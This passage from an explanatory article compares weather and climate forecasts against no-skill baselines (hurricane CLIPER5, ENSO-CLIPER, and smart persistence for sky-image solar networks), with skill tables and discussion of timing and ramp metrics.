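| Linear model, artificial and real weather | 2.5 | 7.4 | 15.3 |

Every method in the table beats damped persistence, but over land climatology also beats it, by almost 10%. This cannot happen for a stationary series when the damping factor is right. One possible explanation is that the climate is warming, and a reference based on the latest 20 years reflects the warming better than averages from a longer record. Another is that the spread of the damped forecast is simple bell-shaped noise, while the spread of climatology consists of real past outcomes. Over land, the methods should therefore be compared with climatology,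 and none of them is significantly better than it in the global average.

The correction for past errors matters too. Without it, ECMWF's forecasts over land are 19.3% worse than climatology, and so worse than damped persistence.

Damped persistence beats climatology only over the tropical ocean, and not by a statistically significant margin. Sea surface temperature changes slowly there, and the air above it follows. The other methods also do best in this region. Like damped persistence, the linear model multiplies present anomalies by fixed factors, but it works with large-scale patterns, so the forecast for one place can draw on anomalies elsewhere. The best version used 50 patterns when trained on only the real record and 350 with the artificial weather. Over the tropical ocean, the artificial weather raised the model's improvement on climatology from 8.2% to 15.3%.

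## Hurricane and El Niño forecasts judged against climatology and persistence

A literal persistence forecast for a hurricane would leave the storm where it is, and almost any other forecast would beat it. A storm moving at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour, each 1.85 km) travels 480 nautical miles in two days, so hurricane forecasters need a reference that keeps the storm moving. For El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, the latest ocean temperature is an excellent forecast at some times of year, because the ocean changes slowly, but it is nearly useless at others. In each field, researchers built a regression that combines climatology and persistence, and call its output a "no-skill" forecast.

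### How CLIPER works

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind speed every six hours, for lead times up to five days. It judges its position forecasts against CLIPER5, the five-day version of a model called CLIPER, short for "climatology and persistence". CLIPER5 is a regression on the storm's position, its recent motion and the time of year, fitted to Atlantic storms from 1931 to 2004 and eastern Pacific storms from 1949 to 2004. It uses no information about the current atmosphere, including the winds that steer the storm. Its forecast is roughly the average path that past storms took from the same place when moving the same way.

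The counterpart for wind speed is Decay-SHIFOR5. It runs a similar regression for intensity, then weakens the storm at a fixed rate whenever the forecast track crosses land. The track comes from CLIPER5, so the reference doesn't depend on any weather model. In the Atlantic, the land adjustment lowers the reference's error by about 5 to 15% over the first three days.

In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) apply the usual skill formula to the average error in nautical miles or knots, with these two models as references, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores based on squared errors. An NHC skill of 0.72 means that the average error is 28% of the reference's. If the errors of both forecasts had the same spread relative to their averages, the skill on squared errors would be 0.92.

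The agency measures skill this way because some storms are easier to forecast than others. If CLIPER5's errors are unusually small in a season, the storms moved unusually regularly, and a small official error deserves less credit. Critics say CLIPER5 and Decay-SHIFOR5 are poor measures of difficulty and have proposed using the average of several weather models as the baseline instead. NHC tested this objection on the 1990 to 2009 seasons. CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors one day ahead, 40% at three days and 23% at five days. For intensity, Decay-SHIFOR5's errors explained 50 to 69% of the variance across all lead times.

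This defence is reasonable for the one-day baseline but weak for the five-day baseline. If CLIPER5 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in five-day errors, a rise or fall in one season's five-day skill is poor evidence of whether the forecasters improved or got worse. Cangialosi and colleagues accept that the baselines are less useful for small samples, such as a single storm.

A fair baseline also uses only the data available when the forecast was made. After each season NHC reconstructs a smoothed "best track" for every storm, and CLIPER5 has much smaller errors when it starts from this track than from the estimates available at the time. NHC therefore scores its real-time forecasts against a CLIPER5 that uses real-time inputs.

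### The 2025 season

The table gives the official Atlantic forecasts for 2025, with track errors in nautical miles and intensity errors in knots.

| Lead time | Track error | CLIPER5's error | Track skill | Intensity error | Decay-SHIFOR5's error | Intensity skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.1 | 41.5 | 0.52 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.27 |
| 24 hours | 32.6 | 89.2 | 0.63 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 0.31 |
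| 48 hours | 53.4 | 190.6 | 0.72 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 0.41 |
| 72 hours | 85.2 | 293.6 | 0.71 | 15.8 | 31.6 | 0.50 |
| 96 hours | 110.5 | 381.4 | 0.71 | 17.5 | 35.4 | 0.51 |
| 120 hours | 162.0 | 438.5 | 0.63 | 20.4 | 37.8 | 0.46 |

Skill is lowest at 12 hours, when the storm's current motion is still a good guide to where it will go. Part of the error in 12-hour forecasts is also unavoidable, because the smoothed best track can be 5 to 10 miles from the storm's actual position at a given hour.

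The intensity forecasts show why NHC reports skill as well as error. At 72 hours the official error was 45% larger than its 2020 to 2024 average, but Decay-SHIFOR5's error was 65% larger than its own average, so official skill rose from 0.43 to 0.50. Three storms reached Category 5, and storms strengthened by at least 30 knots within a day on 23 occasions. Decay-SHIFOR5 is a regression on average past behaviour and will rarely forecast such a jump, so forecasters gain skill in a season with many jumps if they anticipate even some of them. Mittermaier's warning about persistent weather applies here in reverse, because skill can rise when the reference gets worse.

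In the eastern Pacific, comparing NHC's track errors with CLIPER5's helps separate better forecasting from easier storms. NHC's 12-hour error was 17% below its five-year average, but CLIPER5's was also 15% lower, so most of the improvement came from easier storms, and skill rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. At 72 hours, NHC's error was 32% lower and CLIPER5's was only 12% lower, and skill rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

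NHC also scores forecasts of rapid strengthening separately, as solar forecasters do with sudden changes in sunlight. It uses the same equitable threat score as for rain, but without the correction for chance hits. False alarms lower this score as much as misses do, so a model cannot do well by forecasting rapid strengthening every time. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than all the models compared, in both oceans.

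### AI models with track skill, and models without intensity skill

In 2025 NHC used AI models operationally for the first time. Most weather models finish their runs too late for the forecaster, so NHC takes the previous run and shifts it to start from the storm's observed position and intensity. The skill scores below are calculated from the errors that Cangialosi and colleagues report for Atlantic cases that every model forecast, 170 at 24 hours and 59 at 120 hours. The sample leaves out the first two storms of the season, when the Google DeepMind model was not yet available.

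| Forecast | Track, 24 h | Track, 72 h | Track, 120 h | Intensity, 24 h | Intensity, 72 h | Intensity, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Google DeepMind, average of many runs | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| HCCA, a weighted blend of models | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
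| GFS, the US physics-based model | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

At 72 hours the DeepMind model's track error was 18% smaller than NHC's, but its skill was only 0.05 higher. Both forecasts have much smaller errors than CLIPER5, so the difference between them looks small in skill scores. R² has the same problem for slowly changing series. CLIPER5 is still a good measure of how hard a season was to forecast, but skill relative to it no longer clearly separates the best track forecasts.

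Some models that forecast track well still show little or no skill at intensity when judged against the same two references. ECMWF's physics-based model has a track skill of 0.65 at 72 hours but almost no intensity skill. In the eastern Pacific, its intensity errors were larger than Decay-SHIFOR5's at every lead time. ECMWF's AI model had smaller track errors than NHC's official forecast in 2025 but essentially no intensity skill, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It greatly underestimated how strong storms were, as one would expect if it smooths out small, intense features. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. The correction does not yet apply to the set of many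 runs that hurricane forecasters prefer, only to the single forecast.

James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled preliminary figures for 2026 up to 6 September, in which the DeepMind model's track errors were lower than NHC's, by as much as 30% at five days. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in mid-October. These figures cover the Pacific and the Atlantic together, and the Atlantic's share is small. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only ten named Atlantic storms and one hurricane, Isaias. The DeepMind model forecast Isaias's landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead, while the older physics-based models were at least a day late and too far west.

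NHC's forecasters use a different kind of persistence when they change a forecast gradually from one issue to the next. They accept some loss of accuracy because people planning an evacuation need stable advice. If every forecast made the best use of the available information, nobody could predict the direction of the next revision. With gradual adjustment, a shift east tends to be followed by another shift east. Revisions are just as predictable when models swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, a pattern Local 10 describes. For Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts at first jumped around far more than NHC's.

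### A no-skill forecast for El Niño

El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, are the two phases of an irregular cycle called the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO). Forecasters track it mainly through the sea surface temperature anomaly in Niño 3.4, a region of the central Pacific. Until the late 1990s, most researchers considered an ENSO forecast skilful if it was more accurate than assuming that anomaly would persist.

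Knaff and Landsea thought persistence was too easy to beat and gave an example. In September 1987, during an El Niño, the temperature anomaly in the neighbouring Niño 3 region was 2.03 °C. By January 1988 it had fallen to 0.75 °C, and a strong La Niña followed within a few months. A persistence forecast made in January predicted continued warmth, so any model that forecast a return to normal would have beaten it, and so could anyone who had noticed that the temperature was falling.

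Their alternative, ENSO-CLIPER, therefore adds the recent trend. It has 14 possible predictors. Six are the forecast quantity's average over the last one, three or five months and its change over similar periods. The other eight are the three-month average and trend of four related indices, including temperatures elsewhere in the Pacific and a measure of air pressure. A predictor enters an equation only if it is statistically significant and explains at least 2.5% more of the variance. There is a separate equation for each starting month, each of eight lead times and each of five indices, 480 in all. In 69 cases no predictor qualified, so ENSO-CLIPER forecasts the long-term average.

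Two of the equations for forecasts of Niño 3.4 issued on 1 January show how this differs from persistence:

January–March anomaly = 0.065 + 0.693 × (December anomaly)

July–September anomaly = 0.193 − 0.499 × (October–December anomaly) + 1.511 × (three-month trend in Niño 4, further west)

Suppose the Niño 3.4 anomaly was 2 °C throughout the autumn and early winter, and Niño 4 showed no trend. Persistence forecasts 2 °C for both January to March and July to September. ENSO-CLIPER forecasts 1.5 °C for the first period and −0.8 °C for the second. The second forecast is negative because in the records from 1950 to 1994 a warm winter tended to precede a cool summer. ENSO-CLIPER's equation for January to March is damped persistence plus a small constant. Its equation for July to September has a negative damping factor, so it is no longer persistence in the ordinary sense.

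### Strong persistence in winter and weak persistence in spring

El Niño events tend to begin in the northern spring, peak in winter and fade the following spring. An anomaly in September will therefore probably last until December, but an anomaly in March is a poor predictor of summer conditions. Forecasters call this drop in predictability the spring barrier. The table gives Knaff and Landsea's correlations for Niño 3.4 when the target season begins three months after the forecast. They had already lowered these correlations to allow for overfitting.

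| Target season | Issued on | Persistence | ENSO-CLIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May | 1 December | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| June–August | 1 March | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| September–November | 1 June | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| December–February | 1 September | 0.85 | 0.89 |

An average over the year would hide this pattern. A model could match ENSO-CLIPER in three seasons, have a correlation of zero for June to August, when new events develop, and still have an average correlation of 0.58, slightly above the 0.57 of persistence. It would have skill by the traditional test, although it could not forecast the start of an El Niño. Persistence cannot either, because it always forecasts that a normal ocean will stay normal.

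ENSO models have beaten persistence over one period and then forecast poorly in the next. An evaluation of five models for 1982 to 1993 found correlations of around 0.65 for forecasts two seasons ahead, so they explained about 40% of the variance, against 5% for persistence. In June 1994, however, nearly all the published models forecast that no El Niño was imminent, and half a year later a mature one was under way. The one model that had forecast the warming missed the next La Niña and predicted a very strong El Niño for 1996 that did not occur. Knaff and Landsea compared five models with ENSO-CLIPER over 1993 to 1996 and found that only one clearly beat it, at a single lead time. All of them, including ENSO-CLIPER, did poorly.

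### Twelve models and the El Niño of 1997–98

The 1997–98 El Niño was the first major one that many groups tried to forecast as it happened. Weather services warned of its effects months ahead, and *Science* ran a report headlined "Models win big in forecasting El Niño". Landsea and Knaff (2000) tested that claim in *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting*.

Landsea and Knaff compared ENSO-CLIPER and persistence with twelve models whose forecasts appeared in public bulletins at the time. Six were statistical models, which extrapolate from past data. The other six were at least partly physics-based, ranging from simplified equations for the upper ocean to full models of ocean and atmosphere. They scored the forecasts for seven successive three-month seasons, from early 1997 to mid-1998, by root-mean-square error. The table gives the errors in °C of the models that predict Niño 3.4, for forecasts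 issued six months before the target season began. The onset and decay columns each cover the two seasons around that stage.

| Forecast | Onset | Decay | Whole event |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENSO-CLIPER | 0.32 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Persistence | 0.43 | 2.73 | 2.06 |
| US weather service's full physics-based model | 0.22 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Scripps/Max Planck, part physics and part statistics | 1.14 | 0.51 | 1.43 |
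| Canonical correlation analysis, statistical | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Constructed analogues, statistical | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.22 |

The US weather service's model deserved some of the praise, because its error at the onset was 31% smaller than ENSO-CLIPER's. But at the decay its error was more than three times as large. The Scripps/Max Planck model forecast the onset poorly and the decay well. No model succeeded at both stages at this lead time.

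Over the whole event, none of the twelve models had a smaller error than ENSO-CLIPER at leads of zero, three or six months, but a few did at nine and twelve months. Canonical correlation analysis, which relates past patterns of temperature and pressure to later ones, had errors of 1.13 °C at nine months and 1.12 °C at twelve, compared with 1.38 and 1.48 °C for ENSO-CLIPER. Its errors still exceeded 1 °C, which Landsea and Knaff considered too large for a useful forecast because a strong event could no longer be distinguished from a moderate one.

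Forecasts that had not beaten a regression looked like a great success partly because the early verdict was based only on the onset, before the models had missed the decay. The onset was also an easy test. Landsea and Knaff dated it from the first three months in which the anomaly exceeded 0.4 °C, and even persistence was off by only 0.43 °C at that stage. But six to eleven months ahead, no model, including ENSO-CLIPER, forecast even half of the record event's peak.

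The choice of reference mattered even more for this El Niño, which rose and collapsed within about 18 months, so a temperature from six months earlier was a very poor forecast. On the squared-error skill score used earlier, the US weather service's model scores 0.71 against persistence and −0.10 against ENSO-CLIPER for the same forecasts. An older physics-based model from the Lamont-Doherty observatory had exactly the same error as persistence at this lead time, 2.51 °C in Niño 3. That put it on the threshold of skill by the traditional standard, but its squared error was 2.3 times that of ENSO-CLIPER.

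The successful warnings did not depend on the models. Once the warming was established in mid-1997, forecasters could expect it to last into winter, as most El Niños do, and they knew from past events that this meant a wet, stormy winter in the southern United States and a warm one in the north. The most skilful tools for forecasting seasonal rainfall in the United States were statistical summaries of previous events.

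Seven forecasts at each lead time, all of one event, are too few for a meaningful significance test, as Landsea and Knaff acknowledge. The gap between 1.11 and 1.06 °C shows that the physics-based model had no clear advantage, but it is weak evidence of which of the two is better. Landsea and Knaff's later paper, *How much "skill" was there in forecasting ENSO from 1996 through 2002* (2002), defined skill as a significant improvement over ENSO-CLIPER.

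### Later evaluations and the El Niño of 2026

Van Oldenborgh, Balmaseda and colleagues (2005) compared ECMWF's seasonal forecasts with statistical models over 15 years. Their relative skill depended strongly on the season. The physics-based models were better at forecasting the onset of El Niño and La Niña, the stage where they had also done best in 1997. Persistence cannot forecast an onset, and an annual average can hide a model's skill at doing so.

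The starting state also matters at longer leads. EconoTimes' *Study Finds La Niña Starts Improve One-Year ENSO Forecast Skill* describes October 2026 research on more than 7,500 past forecast runs from nine countries. Forecasts a year ahead were better when they started during a La Niña and less reliable when they started from neutral conditions, where the forecaster must predict an event that has not yet begun.

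Forecasters again announced success with the El Niño of 2026. In mid-May the US Climate Prediction Center put the chance of El Niño at about 82% by mid-year and 96% for the coming winter, according to Space Daily's *Forecasters say a strong El Niño is building again in the Pacific* (2026). Hausfather (2026), in *The Strongest El Niño Ever*, calculated in July that the median forecast of 14 models was a peak of 3.6 °C, compared with a record of 2.75 °C. In November the head of NOAA, which runs the US weather service, said the agency had accurately predicted the very strong El Niño months in advance.

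The May forecast is more impressive because the centre issued it in spring for the following winter, whereas by October persistence alone would have forecast a strong event. The Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), dated 8 October, gives an anomaly of 2.1 °C in Niño 3.4 and an 83% chance that the October–December average would reach at least 2.5 °C, more than any event since 1950. A model that copied its input would have forecast 2.1 °C, so this is a forecast of change. The data to score it will be complete at the end of December. Even if it proves right, establishing skill would take many more events, and the scores of persistence and ENSO-CLIPER for the same months.

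### Whether persistence should count as skill

Landsea and Knaff define zero skill as the accuracy of a forecast based on persistence, climatology and trend. They reason that anyone can get this information with almost no effort, so a forecasting centre should get credit only for what it adds. They also suggested that weather services reconsider how much staff and computing they devote to physics-based ENSO models while statistical models that needed little computing did as well. Van den Dool's view that forecasting is about the rate of change also supports giving no credit for persistence.

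Other forecasters object that persistence is a real source of predictability, and that a good forecast should include it and get credit for it. A water manager who asks in September whether the Pacific will be warm in winter benefits from a reliable answer, however simple the method behind it. A physics-based model also has to keep an anomaly going for as long as the real ocean does, and in 1997–98 several models had larger errors than ENSO-CLIPER even for the season just beginning.

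ENSO-CLIPER is also a questionable zero line for skill. It uses trends in one part of the Pacific to forecast another, so it captures how El Niño moves and reverses as well as how long it lasts. Landsea and Knaff reply that this is only the average course of past events, and that ENSO forecasting needs a stricter standard than plain persistence. The second point is sound, but it is misleading to say that a model has "no skill" because it only matches that stricter standard. ENSO-CLIPER's six-month forecasts had a correlation of 0.75 with the temperatures observed in 1997–98, so a model that ties with it has real forecasting ability but hasn't justified its extra complexity.

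Squaring the correlations in the seasonal table gives the share of variance that each forecast can explain after the best rescaling. For winter, persistence explains 72% and ENSO-CLIPER 79%. For summer, they explain 4% and 36%. ENSO-CLIPER therefore removes 25% of the squared error that damped persistence leaves in winter, and 34% in summer. Using only persistence as the baseline makes the summer forecast look better, although the winter forecast is far more reliable. The winter forecast looks excellent against climatology alone, but most of its score comes from copying the autumn.

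Skill against climatology measures how much a user can rely on the forecast, while skill against persistence measures what the model contributed. A forecasting centre can publish both by season. A claim that a model predicted an El Niño needs to be backed by skill against persistence.

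## Solar forecasts from pictures of the sky

Solar forecasters predict irradiance, the solar power that reaches each square metre of ground, because it largely determines the output of solar panels. Over the next half hour, most of the uncertainty comes from individual clouds passing in front of the sun, so many groups train neural networks to forecast irradiance from fisheye-camera pictures of the sky. These forecasts need a reference that accounts for the sun's movement, much as hurricane forecasts need one that keeps the storm moving.

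The timing of a forecast matters as much as its average accuracy. A diesel generator that backs up solar panels needs a few minutes to warm up before it can take over, as *SPIN* (2021) explains. If the forecast drops only after a cloud has covered the sun, the generator will start too late.

### Smart persistence

The clear-sky index is the measured irradiance divided by the irradiance that a cloudless sky would give at the same place and time. Forecasters calculate the cloudless value from the position of the sun and a model of the atmosphere. Smart persistence holds the index constant while the sun moves:

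forecast = (irradiance now / clear-sky irradiance now) × clear-sky irradiance at the target time

Suppose the clear-sky irradiance is 300 W/m² at 8:00 and 500 W/m² at 9:00. An instrument measures 240 W/m² at 8:00, so the clear-sky index is 0.8. The haze then thickens slightly, and at 9:00 the instrument measures 360 W/m². The table compares three forecasts issued at 8:00. One multiplies the 9:00 clear-sky value by the site's average index, 0.84, without using the morning's measurement.

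| Forecast for 9:00 | Value (W/m²) | Error (W/m²) | Skill against plain persistence | Skill against smart persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain persistence | 240 | −120 | 0 | −8 |
| Smart persistence | 400 | 40 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Clock and average cloudiness | 420 | 60 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

A model that had learned only the time of day and the usual cloudiness would have a skill of 0.75 against plain persistence, but it would be clearly worse than smart persistence. The two references differ less at short lead times. In this example, the clear-sky irradiance rises by about 33 W/m² over ten minutes, while a passing cloud can remove several hundred.

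Smart persistence is least reliable near sunrise and sunset, when the clear-sky value is small and hard to model. In a test set from an observatory near Paris, Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul (2026, *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index*) found 68 cases with a clear-sky index above 2, all with the sun less than 10° above the horizon. Many studies leave out times when the sun is this low.

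The error of smart persistence, like that of the hurricane reference CLIPER5, indicates how hard conditions are to forecast. *SolarBench* (Nie, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared this error with the errors of neural networks at sites on several continents. The correlation across sites was typically above 0.85, so the networks tended to do worse where cloudiness was less persistent.

### Four networks tested near Paris

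Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2021), in *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images*, trained four kinds of network on data from the same French observatory. The camera took two pictures every two minutes, a short exposure that shows the area around the sun and a long one that shows the rest of the sky. Each network received the last five pairs, covering eight minutes, along with the measured irradiance and the sun's position at those times. The training set had 35,000 samples from 2017, and the test set had 10,000 from 2019.

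The networks differ in how they handle time. The CNN, a convolutional network, searches the pictures for visual patterns but has no component for tracking their order. The CNN+LSTM passes what it finds in each pair to a second network that keeps a running memory. The 3D-CNN uses filters that span several pictures at once. The ConvLSTM keeps a running memory laid out like a map, so it can represent both where and when things are. The table gives each network's skill relative to smart persistence for forecasts ten minutes ahead, after training on squared error.

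| Network | Skill on root-mean-square error | Skill on mean squared error | Skill on mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.18 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| CNN+LSTM | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 3D-CNN | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Solar forecasters usually calculate skill from root-mean-square error, so the best result appears in the literature as 20.4%. Weather forecasters use mean squared error, which gives a skill of 0.37 for the same forecasts. The networks barely beat smart persistence on absolute error. Their losses in steady conditions cancel most of their gains in changeable ones, as with the hourly temperature maps. *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting* (2026) also reports skill that is usually below zero on steady days and higher on variable ones.

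Paletta and colleagues concluded that the networks behaved like a "very smart persistence model". On the morning of 26 July 2019, all four forecast a peak in irradiance about ten minutes late, exactly when the persistence forecast peaked. On another morning, irradiance swung up and down, and the persistence forecast was high whenever the actual irradiance was low. The networks forecast values in between, which avoided the largest errors but got none of the swings right.

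Other results from the benchmark fit this description. Doubling the training data raised the skill of every network, and the CNN, which has no special way of representing time, scored within half a percentage point of the best. If the networks' skill came from following clouds, the gap should have been larger. Skill also rose with lead time, from 7.5–10.8% at two minutes to 19.7–22.4% at thirty, even though a cloud that will cover the sun in half an hour may not yet be in the picture.

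### How the ramp score works

A ramp is a rapid rise or fall in irradiance, usually caused by a cloud covering or uncovering the sun. The ramp score compares the ramps in a forecast with those in the observations. The "swinging door" algorithm first simplifies each curve into straight segments, extending a segment until a point falls too far from its trend and then starting a new one. Paletta and colleagues set this tolerance at 5% of the day's highest clear-sky irradiance. The score is the average absolute difference between the slopes of the two simplified curves, in W/m² per minute, and lower is better.

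Smart persistence scored 28.9, and the networks scored between 19.6 and 21.6, depending on how they were trained. That is an improvement of 25 to 32%, but it does not show that the networks predicted any ramps. Suppose irradiance falls from 800 to 300 W/m² between 10:00 and 10:10 and is otherwise steady for an hour. The table gives the scores of three forecasts over that hour, ignoring the sun's movement.

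| Forecast | Minutes × slope error | Ramp score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fall, ten minutes late | 20 × 50 | 16.7 |
| Half the fall, ten minutes late | 10 × 50 + 10 × 25 | 12.5 |
| No fall at all | 10 × 50 | 8.3 |

The score penalizes a late ramp twice, once when the real curve falls and the forecast does not, and again when the forecast falls later. Halving the forecast ramp cuts the score by a quarter, about as much as the networks gained, and a flat line cuts it further. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) avoids the double penalty by aligning the two curves in time before calculating the ramp score. The score then measures only their shape, so lateness has to be measured separately.

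### How the temporal distortion index works

The temporal distortion index uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one series in time until it best matches another. This produces a path that pairs each moment of the forecast with a moment of the observations. If neither series needs adjusting, the path is the diagonal of a square. The path moves to one side of the diagonal when the forecast is late and to the other when it is early. The index is the area between the path and the diagonal, as a percentage of the area under the diagonal.

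Paletta and colleagues used sequences of 100 readings taken two minutes apart, so a forecast that repeats the observed curve ten minutes late lies five readings off the diagonal and has an index of about 10%. Delays of two and six minutes give about 2% and 6%. In *ECLIPSE*, a follow-up study at the same observatory, Paletta, Hu and colleagues (2021) measured 1.9%, 5.2% and 8.4% for smart persistence at lead times of two, six and ten minutes, all of it from lateness. Smart persistence therefore behaves much like the observed curve delayed by the lead time.

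The temporal distortion mix measures how much of a forecast's distortion is late rather than early. It equals twice the late part divided by the total, minus one, so it ranges from −1 for a forecast that is always early to 1 for one that is always late. The late and early parts below are calculated from the index and the mix that the 2021 benchmark reports for networks trained on squared error.

| Forecast, ten minutes ahead | Index (%) | Mix | Late part (%) | Early part (%) |
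|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 7.8 | 0.79 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| CNN | 10.5 | 0.34 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| CNN+LSTM | 10.0 | 0.34 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 3D-CNN | 9.4 | 0.49 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| ConvLSTM | 9.8 | 0.64 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

The mix is lower for every network than for smart persistence, but only because the networks added errors in the early direction. The late part is about the same as for smart persistence, and it is larger for the ConvLSTM, which had the highest skill. This is the best numerical evidence in the benchmark that the networks were no quicker than smart persistence to respond to a cloud.

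### Why squared error rewards a late forecast

Suppose the sun is shining, irradiance is 800 W/m², and an approaching cloud will reduce it to 300 W/m². The pictures show the cloud but not exactly when it will arrive, and there is one chance in four that it will be covering the sun ten minutes from now. The expected errors of three possible forecasts are:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error (W/m²) | Mean absolute error (W/m²) |
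|---|---|---|---|
| 800, no change | 62,500 | 250 | 125 |
| 300, the cloud arrives | 187,500 | 433 | 375 |
| 675, the average outcome | 46,875 | 217 | 187.5 |

Forecasting the cloud's arrival is by far the worst choice under squared error. It beats a forecast of no change only if the chance of arrival is above one half, and here it is 0.25. The average outcome is always the best forecast under squared error, and its skill relative to the no-change forecast equals the chance of arrival, 0.25. A network can therefore get a good skill score by lowering its forecast somewhat whenever a cloud looks like it might arrive, without ever forecasting an arrival.

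Once the cloud covers the sun, the measured irradiance drops to 300 W/m². If the cloud is likely to stay, the best forecast for ten minutes later is also close to 300 W/m². The forecast curve therefore shows a small dip before the cloud arrives and a large drop ten minutes after. The delay does not fall below the lead time, a limit the ECLIPSE paper calls the "persistence barrier".

The example also explains the poor scores on absolute error. The median outcome minimizes expected absolute error, and it is 800 W/m² as long as the chance that the cloud arrives is below one half. Smart persistence already forecasts 800 W/m², so lowering the forecast increases the expected error.

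The forecasts don't have to be late. If the pictures showed a 90% chance that the cloud would arrive, the best forecast would be 350 W/m², and the curve would drop on time. The networks may be late because the pictures don't contain enough information about timing, or because the networks fail to extract it. Paletta and colleagues looked for signs of such a failure inside ECLIPSE, the network introduced in the paper of the same name. The four strongest patterns in its internal representation of the sky were the amount of cloud, the horizontal and vertical position of the sun, and how broken the cloud was. All four are visible in a single picture, so none requires tracking a cloud's motion. Knowing that the cloud is broken is enough to choose a forecast in the middle.

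Another remedy is to change the training objective. *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022) describes a smoothed temporal distortion index that a network can be trained to minimise, and that can penalise late forecasts more heavily than early ones.

### Whether newer models anticipate clouds

Some newer models predict clouds better, but the gains in skill have been small, and the best evidence on ramps comes from a single site.

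ECLIPSE forecasts the next few pictures of the sky, simplified into areas of cloud, clear sky and sun, and derives irradiance from the same internal forecast. Its skill on root-mean-square error was 24.0% at ten minutes, against 19.4% for a ConvLSTM on the same data. The late part of its distortion was 7.5%, compared with 8.4% for smart persistence. When the developers added past irradiance to the inputs and had the network forecast the change, skill rose to 26.3% and the late part fell to 6.3%, which is still three quarters of the figure for smart persistence. *SPIN* reports a similar skill at ten minutes, up to 27.8%.

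Nie and colleagues tested three image-based networks, from studies published up to 2023, on the same terms at several sites. SUNSET is a convolutional network, OmniVision adds satellite images, and the ViT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An MLP, a small network that receives only past irradiance, served as a further comparison. The median skill of the image-based networks was about 10 to 20%. To test ramps, Nie and colleagues counted every five-minute change of more than 0.1 in the clear-sky index, and credited a forecast only if it had a change over the same five minutes, in the same direction and within 30% of the right size. These are the results for the observatory near Paris:

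| Forecast | Skill, 10 min | Ramps caught, 10 min | Skill, 60 min | Ramps caught, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 0% | 7.1% | 0% | 6.7% |
| MLP | 8.2% | 5.4% | −16.9% | 4.1% |
| SUNSET | 21.7% | 3.8% | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| OmniVision | 17.5% | 5.6% | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| ViT | 21.8% | 4.5% | 15.1% | 2.1% |

Smart persistence caught more ramps than any network, although it cannot anticipate one. It repeats every recent ramp at full size, and under broken cloud some of these repeats happen to coincide with new ramps. Counting the ramps caught does not penalise false alarms, so it favours forecasts that swing a lot, just as the ramp score favours flat ones. The networks' low figures are still informative, because a network that could predict the timing of clouds would catch far more than 5% of ramps.

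Wang and You (2026), in *Ultra-Short-Term Photovoltaic Ramp Forecasting via Physics-Guided Generative Sky Video Prediction*, report much better results. Their system generates the next 16 minutes of sky video, then forecasts the output of a solar array at Stanford University from the real and generated pictures. They defined a ramp as a sustained change of at least 20% of the array's capacity. They used the same score as the US National Hurricane Center uses for forecasts of rapid strengthening. It penalises false alarms, so a model does not benefit from constantly forecasting swings. The system scored 96.2% for ramps starting one to four minutes ahead and 84.9% for those starting 13 to 16 minutes ahead. The best competing system scored 86.0% and 67.8%.

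A model that copies its input cannot do well on this test, because a persistence forecast is a flat line over the whole 16 minutes, contains no ramps, and would score zero. For the ramps the system caught that began 13 to 16 minutes ahead, its predicted start times were off by an average of 1.35 minutes, far less than the lead time. This is strong evidence that the system can forecast the arrival of clouds at Stanford.

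It is less clear how far the result carries over to other places and ordinary weather. The test covered 14 days at one site and used only partly cloudy periods. The video clips overlap, so the same ramp appears in many of them. The baseline was also plain persistence. Wang and You calculate that, to cover shortfalls at a 95% reliability target, a grid operator would need a reserve of 29.8% of the array's capacity with their forecasts and 45.3% with persistence. The figure was 33.7% with SkyGPT, an earlier system that also generates future skies, so most of the reduction did not depend on the new system.

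SkyGPT did much worse when Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul rebuilt and tested it for the French observatory. Its root-mean-square error over the next 16 minutes was 70% larger than smart persistence's. The two studies used different sites and implementations, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much a sky generator's performance can vary.

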